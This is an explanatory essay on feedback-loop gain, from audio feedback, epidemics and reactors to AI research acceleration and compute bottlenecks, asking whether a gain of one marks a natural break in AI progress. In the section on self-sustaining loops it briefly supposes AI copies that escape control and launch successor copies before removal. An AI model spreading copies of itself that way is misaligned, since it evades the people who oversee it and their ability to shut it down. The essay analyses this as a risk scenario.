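# Feedback loops that become self-sustaining as natural breaks in AI progress

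## What happens when a feedback loop's gain passes one?

A feedback loop is a process whose output comes back to it as input. The same short piece of mathematics covers feedback loops in acoustics, epidemics, nuclear reactors and economies. Its central quantity is the loop gain, or simply the gain, which is how many units of effect one unit produces after one trip round the loop. A disturbance shrinks on every trip and dies away if the gain is below one, but grows on every trip if the gain is above one.

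Three feedback loops matter for progress in artificial intelligence (AI): AI systems do some of the research that produces better AI systems, a running copy of an AI model could start more copies of itself, and AI products earn revenue that pays for more computing. Most measures of AI progress rise smoothly, so any threshold drawn on them looks arbitrary. The point where a loop's gain passes one is an obvious candidate for a real break, but how good a candidate it is depends on what changes there, which differs between the loops.

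### A microphone and a loudspeaker

Put a microphone in the same room as the loudspeaker that it feeds. A singer sings, the loudspeaker plays the voice, and some of that sound crosses the room to the microphone and goes round again. The singer's voice is the outside input, the part of the signal that the loop did not produce. Suppose a sound leaves the loudspeaker with strength 1 and, after one trip through the air, the microphone and the amplifier, leaves it again with strength 0.5. The gain, written g, is then 0.5. Turning up the amplifier raises it, and so does moving the microphone closer. (A real sound system has a different gain at every pitch, which is why the howl has a definite note. One number is enough here.)

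The time one trip takes is the generation time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University who has written on the mathematics of self-improving AI, uses the same example with the microphone 30 metres from the loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel that far, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. In most rooms the steps are too short to hear.

Now let the singer produce one brief note of strength 1. The loudspeaker plays it at strength 1, then at g, then at g × g, and so on. The total effect of the note, called S here, is

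S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiply both sides by g and the result is the same list without its first term:

g × S = g + g² + g³ + …

Subtract the second line from the first and everything cancels except the 1, which leaves S − g × S = 1, or

S = 1/(1 − g).

The amplification factor is the total effect of one unit of outside input. It is 2 at a gain of 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 100 at 0.99. The small increase in gain from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds far more to the factor than the larger increase from 0.5 to 0.9.

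The same factor applies when the singer holds the note. On each trip, the singer adds sound of strength 1 to the fading remains of the earlier sound, and the volume settles at 1/(1 − g). It comes within one percent of that level after about 7 trips at a gain of 0.5, about 44 at 0.9, and about 460 at 0.99. A loop with a gain just below one therefore amplifies the sound a lot but settles slowly, and for some time a listener could mistake it for a loop that will never settle.

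The derivation of 1/(1 − g) assumes that the gain g is below one. After n trips the exact sum is (1 − gⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − g), which approaches 1/(1 − g) only if gⁿ⁺¹ shrinks to zero. At a gain of exactly one, or unity gain, the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so a held note gets louder by the same amount on each trip and never settles at a level. At a gain of 1.05 the sum has no finite value, and the formula gives −20, which is meaningless as a loudness.

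A small difference in gain therefore has a large effect over many trips if one gain is below one and the other is above it. Suppose one loop has a gain of 0.95, another has a gain of 1.05, and each starts with one unit. After one trip they hold 0.95 and 1.05, and most listeners would struggle to tell them apart. After 10 trips they hold 0.60 and 1.63. After 100 trips, which take ten seconds in Ord's room, the subcritical loop (gain below one) holds about 0.006 and the supercritical loop (gain above one) holds about 131, some 22,000 times as much.

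The howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches full power. Extra signal then produces no extra sound, and the gain falls back to one, which holds the volume steady. The gain stays above one only while the signal is small compared with whatever limits it. Ord makes the same point about exponential growth in general, which often fits the early part of an S-shaped curve.

### How fast a supercritical loop grows

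The gain alone gives growth per trip. To get growth per second or per year, start from the size after n trips,

N = N₀ × gⁿ,

where N₀ is the starting size. If one trip takes a time T, then n = t/T trips fit into a time t. Substituting this, and writing g as e raised to the power ln(g), where ln is the natural logarithm, gives

N = N₀ × e^(t × ln(g)/T).

The growth rate is therefore ln(g)/T, where g is the gain and T is the generation time. It is negative when the gain is below one, zero at one and positive above one. For gains close to one, ln(g) is nearly g − 1, so a gain of 1.05 means growth of about 5 percent per trip around the loop.

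A loop with a gain of 1.05 takes about 14 trips to double its contents. That is 1.4 seconds in Ord's room, but about seven years if each trip takes six months, as it might when the loop involves building a new AI model. A short generation time can more than make up for a low gain. A loop with a gain of 1.1 and a one-week trip multiplies its contents by about 140 in a year, while a loop with a gain of 2 and a one-year trip only doubles them.

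A loop's doubling time alone does not determine its gain. Ord compares a loop that doubles its contents in one second with one that quadruples them in two seconds. Both have a doubling time of one second, but their gains are 2 and 4.

### The same quantity in epidemics and reactors

Epidemiologists call the gain the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* defines the generation time as the interval between one person's infection and when that person infects someone else. The outside input is the traveller who arrives already infected. In a country where R is 0.9, each such traveller leads on average to ten cases, counting the traveller, and then the chain ends. Where R is 1.1, the chain may not end by itself until enough people have become immune to bring R back below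 one.

The growth formula also applies to epidemics. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses, uses it in the rearranged form R = e^(growth rate × T), assuming that every generation interval equals the average, T. Real intervals vary, so the formula is only approximate. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the general relation, which depends on how widely the intervals spread. For example, if R = 2 and every interval is exactly five days, cases double every five days. If the intervals still average five days but vary as widely as the waiting times for a purely random event, the growth rate is (R − 1)/T and cases double in about three and a half days, because the shortest intervals lead to further infections sooner. However the intervals vary, growth is zero when R is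 one.

Nuclear engineers call the gain the multiplication factor, k. An International Atomic Energy Agency training text on reactors defines it as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. In the text's example, a generation starts with 1,400 fast neutrons. A few of them split nuclei while still fast, which raises the number to 1,540. Leakage and unproductive capture then reduce it to 1,340, of which the fuel absorbs only 696. Those 696 produce 1,400 new fast neutrons, so k is 1.

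Each stage multiplies the number by some factor, and k is the product of all the factors. A one percent improvement at any stage therefore raises k by one percent, and one poor stage can keep k below one however good the others are. This is true of any loop with stages in a row.

Reactors also show the amplification factor, because a shut-down reactor still contains a source of stray neutrons. The US Department of Energy (DOE) gives an example with k = 0.6 in its handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993). A single batch of 100 neutrons shrinks to 60, 36, 22, 13, and after eleven generations to nothing. But a source that adds 100 neutrons in every generation raises the population to 250, which is 100/(1 − 0.6). With k at 0.986, the amplification factor is 71.4. The IAEA uses the same source with k = 0.8, and the population reaches 369 after five generations, 457 after ten and 486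 after fifteen, approaching 500. Halving the distance between k and one doubles the final level.

Someone watching a loop from outside can't tell from growth alone whether it sustains itself. As operators start a reactor, they raise k in steps, and the neutron count climbs with each step even while k is below one. Engineers use the pattern of these increases to estimate how far k is from one. Passing one need not be catastrophic. A power reactor runs at k = 1 for steady output, and operators raise k slightly above one when they want more power. They can do this safely because a small share of the neutrons appears seconds late, which lengthens the average generation time.

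### Two thresholds that share a number

Infections, neutrons, running copies of an AI model and dollars of revenue are all temporary. A patient recovers, a nucleus absorbs the neutron, an administrator shuts the copy down, and the company spends the dollar. A stock of such things sustains itself only if each unit leaves at least one replacement on average. If the gain, meaning the average number of replacements per unit, is below one, the stock shrinks towards zero unless someone keeps adding to it.

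For AI copies, the gain is a reproduction number, the average number of successor copies that each copy starts before someone removes it. If it is 0.5, each copy that escapes control leads on average to two copies, including itself, and the outbreak ends. For revenue, the gain is the number of dollars that each dollar spent on computing brings in, provided that the company spends them on computing again. With a gain of 0.8, each dollar of outside input from investors eventually pays for five dollars of computing, but spending on computing dwindles once they stop investing. Above one, growth in either loop is self-sustaining, meaning that it continues with no outside input.

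Knowledge behaves differently, because using it does not deplete it. If all research stopped tomorrow, researchers would still have every method they had found for training AI models more efficiently, and even a small amount of research would add to that stock. The stock therefore won't die out, but it is an open question whether its growth speeds up or slows down as it accumulates.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, answer this question with E, the elasticity of new improvements with respect to A, the efficiency of AI algorithms. If A rises by one percent, the yearly addition to A rises by E percent. As A rises, AI speeds up research more, but research also gets harder because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. E combines both effects. In the simplest case, where E is constant, the yearly addition is proportional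 to Aᴱ. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to Aᴱ⁻¹.

Everything depends on the sign of E − 1. Suppose A doubles:

- If E is 0.5, the yearly addition rises by a factor of 1.41, which is less than A itself rose, so the percentage growth rate falls to 71 percent of what it was.
- If E is 1, the addition doubles too and the growth rate stays the same. This is ordinary exponential growth.
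- If E is 1.5, the addition rises by a factor of 2.83 and the growth rate goes up by 41 percent.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With E at 0.5, the next doublings take 1.4 years, 2 years, 2.8 years and so on, so progress never stops but keeps slowing. With E at 1.5, they take 0.71 years, 0.5 years, 0.35 years and so on. Including the first year, these times form the same kind of sum as the echoes of the singer's note, with 0.71 in place of g. On paper, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 years.

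Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects growth to reach infinity by a fixed date. He points out that the equation treats feedback as instantaneous, whereas a real trip round the research loop takes time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth then stays finite, though it can still outpace any exponential.

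Cunningham and colleagues call the regime with E above one self-sustaining acceleration, which they define with outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power held fixed. Testing for it therefore means keeping those inputs constant and checking whether the growth rate rises, whereas testing for self-sustaining growth means removing them and checking whether the stock survives.

A loop can pass the first test without passing the second. In an epidemic with a constant R and a constant generation time, one percent more cases cause one percent more new cases, so the elasticity is exactly one, whether R is 1.1 or 10. The epidemic with the higher R grows much faster, but both grow by a constant percentage, so neither accelerates in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. An epidemic would accelerate only if R rose or the generation time fell as the disease spread, and immunity usually lowers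 R.

Even so, one is the threshold in both places because a research lead can also reproduce itself. Imagine two identical research programmes, except that one starts with algorithms one percent more efficient. As both advance, the lead shrinks in percentage terms if E is below one and widens if E is above one. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds a reproduction number for AI research, R, on this idea by dividing the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In his model, small gains compound over successive development cycles when R is above one and fade when it is below. Where the length of the development cycle, T, sets the pace, the gains compound at a rate of ln(R)/T, the same formula as for an epidemic.

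Burtsev also finds that more researchers or more computing can speed up progress without moving the system's gain across one. This result comes from his simplest model, not a measurement, but it fits the reactor that grows brighter while still subcritical. It means that fast progress in AI is weak evidence about whether the research loop's gain is above or below one.

| Loop | Threshold at one | What has to exceed one | Below one | Above one |
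|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI copies | Self-sustaining growth | Successors per copy before removal | Copies die out unless people launch more | Copies multiply without further launches |
| AI revenue | Self-sustaining growth | Dollars earned and reinvested per dollar of computing | Computing shrinks unless investors add money | Computing expands without investors |
| AI research | Self-sustaining acceleration | Percentage rise in new improvements per one percent rise in efficiency | Progress continues but slows | Progress speeds up with outside inputs constant |

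## Why would that point count as a natural break in AI progress?

Companies build and deploy AI in small steps, and no single step looks like the one to refuse. Suppose a company trains each new model with ten percent more computing power than the last. Anyone who accepted the previous model has little reason to object to the next, which is only slightly more capable. Yet after 25 steps, the company uses almost eleven times as much computing power as it did at the start.

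In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a worse version, in which each step also changes the person who takes the next one. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one percent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. Suppose that any version of Gandhi is willing to become five percent more murderous than he currently is, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills, but by then he has only 95 percent of his original reluctance and is willing to take five more. This repeats until he is a murderer, which the original Gandhi would never have agreed to. Alexander thinks real slippery slopes work like this when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about what the rule should be.

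Alexander suggests choosing a stopping point in advance and attaching a penalty to passing it. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to see it as the obvious one.

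### Why some limits hold in war

Schelling studied limited war, in which enemies hold back some of their weapons or leave some territory alone, usually without being able to negotiate the terms. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposes a game in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. They may restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, the rate of use or anything else. Schelling predicts that people who choose simple, all-or-nothing limits will match each other, while those who choose other kinds will match few others or none.

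Nuclear weapons come in a continuous range of sizes, so someone who proposes a maximum size of ten kilotons has no reason to expect the other players to write ten rather than eight or fifteen. Schelling returns to this problem in his later book *Arms and Influence*, in passages reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). He asks why, if ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, eleven, twenty or a hundred are not, a question that a rule of "no nuclear weapons" avoids.

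A distinctive limit is also more likely to hold when it is the only obvious one. If one side crosses it, neither side can be confident of finding another place to stop, so both have a reason to respect it. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's Nobel lecture (2005), recounts how Chinese aircraft coming from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The landings had no military value, but they kept the aircraft within the rule.

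### The argument in four premises

A gain of one looks like the kind of line that Schelling's account favours. The case for treating it as a natural break in AI progress has four premises:

1. Capability scales are smooth, so any particular point on them is arbitrary.
2. People hold a line better where something changes in kind than where it changes by degree.
3. When a feedback loop's gain passes one, its long-run outcome changes in kind.
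4. Breaks in AI progress generally have this form.

Schelling and Burtsev each supply part of this argument. Schelling, writing about war, argues that limits hold better at changes in kind. Burtsev says something close to the third premise about AI research. He places the start of self-amplifying progress at a stability boundary that need not coincide with any particular level of capability. He does not propose that boundary as a line for people to agree on, and his model covers only the research loop. Neither author argues that natural breaks in AI progress are generally points where a feedback loop becomes self-sustaining.

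### Are capability scales smooth?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues gave examples of tasks on which small language models scored about as well as chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so it couldn't be predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. If they were right, capability would have natural breaks even without a feedback loop.

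Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits and a model earns credit only if it gets all ten right. If the model gets each digit right 60 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 0.6 percent of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). At 80 percent per digit it scores 11 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 60 percent. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic answers with partial credit for nearly correct ones, the scores rose smoothly.

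Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predict text instead of by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain value and then began to improve, even with smooth scoring. So the scoring explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. Even where performance does start to improve at a particular point, it rises gradually from there, so anyone who wants to limit capability still has to choose how much to allow.

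Whether a jump is large can also depend on what the observer expected. AI Impacts (2015), a research project, measures jumps by how many years of earlier progress they equal. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time in size if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they followed a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when AlexNet, an image-recognition neural network, entered an annual competition in 2012, but that comparison rests on only two earlier years of results, which is a thin basis for a trend. The premise that capability scales are smooth is therefore a good approximation, with some exceptions.

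### Does a change in kind make a line hold?

Nuclear weapons are Schelling's main example of a limit that held, but their physical difference from other weapons does not explain why it held. By the end of the 1950s, the United States could build nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners thought the taboo should not apply to these "little" weapons, yet nobody used them. Schelling concludes that nuclear weapons are different because there is a tradition of treating them as different, and that a limit gets its authority from people's expectations. He thinks even a parallel of latitude can serve as a limit if no better candidate is available. Alexander makes a similar point about his evenings playing a computer game, when midnight is a better time to stop than 12:10 because it is a round number.

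So a line can hold without a change in kind. Even a widely recognised change in kind may not protect a line if someone works to wear it down. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false and wanted to get rid of the taboo. Schelling warns that someone with this aim can cross a line when little is at stake, so that it is no longer in the way when a lot is at stake. Defenders of the nuclear line understood this. In the 1970s, American arms controllers and energy analysts rejected a proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. As far as Schelling could tell, they objected because even useful nuclear explosions would make people more comfortable with them.

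A line can also have exceptions. Alexander points out that several European countries ban Holocaust denial without going on to censor more widely. He suggests that tradition protects such exceptions, or that they are so obvious that nearly everyone accepts them without fearing for their own speech.

A change in kind gives people a reason to expect each other to choose the same place. A gain of one has this advantage over 0.9 or 1.2 because it is the only value at which the long-run outcome changes. But Schelling's bargainers depend on landmarks that everyone can see, such as a river or a mushroom cloud. A loop with a gain just above one looks at first much like a loop with a gain just below it, so a government could cross the line without knowing it, and its rivals might not notice either.

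AI developers and governments may also need natural landmarks less than the enemies in Schelling's examples did, because they can talk to each other. Schelling says that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Developers and governments could similarly agree on a conventional cutoff, such as a fixed amount of training compute.

### What happens when the outside input stops?

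AI copies are the easiest case in which to check the claim that the outcome changes in kind at a gain of one. Suppose people launch 100 copies in every generation. After five generations, a loop with a gain of 0.9 has 410 copies and one with a gain of 1.1 has 611, and both numbers are rising. Then people stop launching copies. Fifty generations later, the first loop has about two copies left and the second, if nothing has limited its growth, has about 72,000.

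This difference does not depend on the units we use. A population that dies out does so whether we count it in single copies or in thousands. Likewise, converting dollars to euros does not change the revenue loop's gain.

The research loop fits the premise less well because its test is whether progress speeds up, and the answer can depend on how progress is measured. With an elasticity E of 0.5, the yearly additions to efficiency grow, but the percentage growth rate falls. If progress is measured by yearly additions, the threshold is an elasticity of zero, because any positive elasticity makes them grow. Percentages are the better measure here, since what matters about an algorithm is how many times less computing it needs for the same result, but a natural break should not depend on the choice of measure.

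The simple equation reaches infinity by a fixed date only if the elasticity is above one, and this difference holds under any change of scale, at least on paper. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that reaching infinity by a fixed date also requires a generation time that rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

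The break in the research loop is therefore less sharp than the difference between copies that die out and copies that multiply. Ord's result also suggests a second possible natural break there, which depends on how fast the generation time shrinks.

### Breaks without loops, and loops without danger

The premise that breaks generally have this form is the hardest to defend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports a search of 37 technological trends that found ten events that each added more to some measure of progress than another century on the previous trend would have. Nuclear weapons are the most striking case that involves a loop, since the explosion is a chain reaction with a gain above one. AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* puts their increase in explosive power per kilogram at about 7,000 years of earlier progress.

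A self-sustaining loop may not fully explain even the sudden arrival of the atomic bomb. In the discussion of a LessWrong post, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argues that people are wrong to attribute it entirely to the physics of a supercritical mass, because engineers also had to scale up the production of uranium and plutonium. Another replies that one can fit almost any story to the history of technology by picking the right metric and time window.

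Other breaks involved no feedback loop. In 1986, the highest temperature at which a material was known to superconduct, meaning carry current without resistance, rose by roughly 150 years' worth of progress in one jump. Grace (2015) attributes this to the discovery of a new class of materials.

People who expect a break in AI progress have also long given reasons that don't involve a feedback loop. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, from the idea that general intelligence might resemble a machine with a missing gear, which does little until someone adds the last part and then does a great deal. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* likewise models an intelligence explosion separately from a jump without self-improvement. The missing gear may not exist. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress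 around the development of AGI* finds no argument convincing enough to raise the chance of a large jump above the very low rate for technologies in general, though it treats the question as open. But doubt about the missing gear isn't enough to show that breaks in AI progress depend on loops, because AI has at least two other breaks that don't.

Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced and that anyone needs to run the model), it can no longer withdraw the model, because other people have the files. This is a change in kind. It doesn't depend on each downloader passing the files on to at least one other person, since a stored file lasts without being replaced.

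A defence can also fail at a definite point while the attacker improves smoothly. Suppose a lock takes a burglar ten hours to pick and a guard comes by every eight hours. Cutting the time to nine hours doesn't help the burglar, but cutting it to seven gets him in. An AI system that finds software flaws faster than the owners can repair them would cross a similar threshold. In both cases one quantity overtakes another, so their ratio passes one, but no feedback loop is needed.

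A gain of one can be defended as a natural break only in the parts of AI progress that run through a feedback loop. A person looking for lines to hold would have to consider publication and failed defences separately, because they would miss both if they watched only the gain.

A feedback loop with a gain above one is not always worth preventing. If each person who forwards a chain letter gets an average of 1.2 others to forward it, the letter spreads without further effort from whoever started it until it runs out of willing recipients, and the harm is some wasted postage. A bakery that earns $1.10 for every dollar it spends on flour and wages, and reinvests all of it, also has a gain above one. How much such a gain matters depends on what the loop multiplies and how large it can get before something stops it, so anyone who proposes a gain of one as a limit for AI has to argue separately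 that the growth beyond it would be dangerous.

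## When does AI research begin to speed itself up?

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

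The argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out how long each improvement takes. If each one takes twice as long to find as the one before, the machines keep improving, but there is no explosion.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates both outcomes with an imaginary laboratory that produces only research papers. Its fixed number of chips can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers.

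Suppose each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, who each write one paper a month. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows down even though the staff keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, two researchers write the next three in a month and a half, and then four researchers need about five weeks for the next doubling. Progress speeds up even though discoveries are still getting harder to make. The dividing line is a factor of two because the staff doubles each time.

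Diminishing returns can therefore prevent Good's explosion, but only if research gets harder faster than the research force grows.

### The return to research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that captures this race, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to train a model to the same level of capability with half the computing power. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises, and L is the amount of research labour.

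The exponent λ (lambda) describes how research output grows with the number of researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. Below 1, they duplicate some of each other's work, so at λ = 0.7, doubling their number raises their output by only 62 percent.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly research gets harder. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ/A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. When β = 1, the growth rate halves, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

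To keep the growth rate steady, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. In terms of growth rates, λ times the growth of labour must equal β times the growth of efficiency, or

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of L.

The return to research, r, is the ratio λ/β. Eth and Davidson define it as the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, which is equivalent when research labour grows at a steady rate. While people do the research, r measures how much progress a growing workforce produces. Progress slows once the workforce stops growing, whatever the value of r, as long as β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues report that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep progressing at a steady pace.

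Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, L rises in proportion to A. (This assumes that running a model gets cheaper as fast as training one does, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly right.) Putting A in place of L gives

dA/dt = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β).

The exponent 1 + λ − β is the elasticity E from the first section. Growth accelerates only if E exceeds one, which happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than one.

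In this example, β = 1, so r equals λ, and the first doubling of A takes six months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That factor is 1.23 at r = 0.7 and 0.81 at r = 1.3.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second doubling | 7.4 months | 6.0 months | 4.9 months |
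| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 6.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Fourth doubling | 11.2 months | 6.0 months | 3.2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 13.8 months | 6.0 months | 2.6 months |
| Rise in efficiency after one year | 3.5 times | 4 times | 4.8 times |
| Rise in efficiency after two years | 9 times | 16 times | 103 times |

After one year, the three cases are so close that a rough measurement might not distinguish them. After two years, efficiency at r = 1.3 is more than eleven times what it is at r = 0.7. In practice, development delays and physical limits would slow the fast case.

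The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how sharply. Eth and Davidson also work through r = 0.7, but in their version each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, compared with 23 percent in the table. They assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1 and β has to be 1.43.

A feedback loop that is slowing down can still produce rapid progress for a while. If the first doubling takes one month, Eth and Davidson's slowing loop improves AI software about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

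Progress can also jump in speed once without continuing to accelerate. The chips that trained a large model can run a very large number of copies of it, so the first AI system able to do all the research might add the equivalent of many thousands of researchers at once, though fewer if it needs an hour of computing to match a second of expert thought. If the research force became ten times as large overnight, progress would become about five times as fast at λ = 0.7. But the jump multiplies L by a constant and leaves the exponents unchanged, so if r is below one, progress would then start to slow again from its higher speed.

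### Why full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient

AI already does part of the research while people do the rest, so the simple case in which AI supplies all the labour is too narrow. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with a chain of elasticities. If algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent, AI models become more capable by some percentage, and their greater capability raises the rate of new discoveries by a further percentage. Multiplying the two elasticities gives the strength of what they call the core feedback loop. The total is

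E = (1 − β) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery),

and progress accelerates by itself when E is above one.

If β is 1.5, the first term is −0.5. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The product is then 1 and E is 0.5, so progress slows. If each 1% gain in capability sped up discovery by 1% instead, the product would be 2, E would be 1.5, and progress would speed up.

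This threshold doesn't depend on the unit used to measure capability, even though capability has no natural unit. If someone replaced every capability score with its square, the effect of efficiency on capability would double and the effect of capability on discovery would halve, leaving their product the same. The threshold is therefore not arbitrary in the way a line on a test score is, which removes one of the doubts about treating it as a natural break.

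The condition becomes easier to compare with r > 1 after one more step. Cunningham and colleagues assume that people, AI systems and experiments combine into a single quantity of research effort. Call the percentage by which this effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent the pass-through. Then E is 1 − β + λ × pass-through, and it exceeds one when

r × pass-through > 1.

When AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, the pass-through is 1 and only r matters.

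Full automation is therefore not enough. If machines do all the research, as Good imagined, the pass-through is 1, but with an r of 0.7 the product is still only 0.7, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Trammell and Korinek, who review economic models of advanced AI, similarly find that automating research would speed up the transformation of economic growth but might not bring it about alone.

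AI research can speed itself up without full automation. Suppose people still do so much of the work that a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to research effort, a pass-through of 0.5. If r is 3, the product of the two is 1.5, which is above one, so progress still accelerates. The pass-through could also exceed one, because better algorithms may make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run.

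One reason to avoid the popular term "recursive self-improvement" is that people use it loosely, as Cunningham and one of his co-authors describe in a note for METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. Some people count any help that AI gives to AI research. Others require growth faster than exponential, or an AI system that improves itself with no human involvement. A laboratory could meet the loosest definition, and even the requirement of full autonomy, with a loop gain below one, which is too low for the feedback to sustain itself.

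### What could hold the loop back

The pass-through can change as AI improves. Suppose a research project takes ten days of thinking followed by ten days of running experiments, and AI speeds up only the thinking, in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Doubling the speed of thinking cuts the project from 20 days to 15. Thinking ten times as fast cuts it to 11 days, and a hundred times as fast to 10.1, but the project can never take less than the ten days needed for the experiments.

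In this example, the pass-through equals the share of the project's time spent thinking. It starts at a half, then falls to a third when thinking is twice as fast and to one eleventh when it is ten times as fast. With r at 3, the product of r and the pass-through falls from 1.5 to 1 and then to 0.27. The loop accelerates at first but stops accelerating once efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt.

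The ten days of experiments could equally be ten days of work that only people can do. Cunningham and colleagues mention research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying. If AI agents write excellent code but choose projects badly, the few people with good judgement limit the pace, and each additional agent adds less than the one before. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), not the Jones of the equation, argues that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the example, AI starts with half the work and ends up thinking a hundred times as fast as people, yet research is only about twice as fast.

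Computing power for experiments is the bottleneck that researchers have argued about most. The argument turns on whether more thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher might get as much from one well-designed experiment as a careless one gets from ten, and then the ten days would shrink too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each answer implies when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips:

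- If thinking readily replaces computing, the condition is r > 1, as before.
- If it replaces computing to a middling degree, the condition is r × (the weight of labour in research) > 1. With labour and computing weighted equally, r has to exceed 2.
- If it replaces computing poorly, fast thinkers end up waiting for experiments, and growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since it would also let an unchanging team of human researchers set off an explosion.

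Whitfill and Wu tried to find out whether computing and people can stand in for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, wages rose steeply relative to the price of computing. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing per employee, the two can probably replace each other. Whitfill and Wu estimated that a one percent rise in wages relative to computing prices went with about 2.6 percent more computing per employee, which suggests that replacement is easy.

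But AI models also grew enormously during that period. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones, each useful experiment needed more computing every year and became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, their estimate fell to about −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more thinking without more experiments would achieve nothing.

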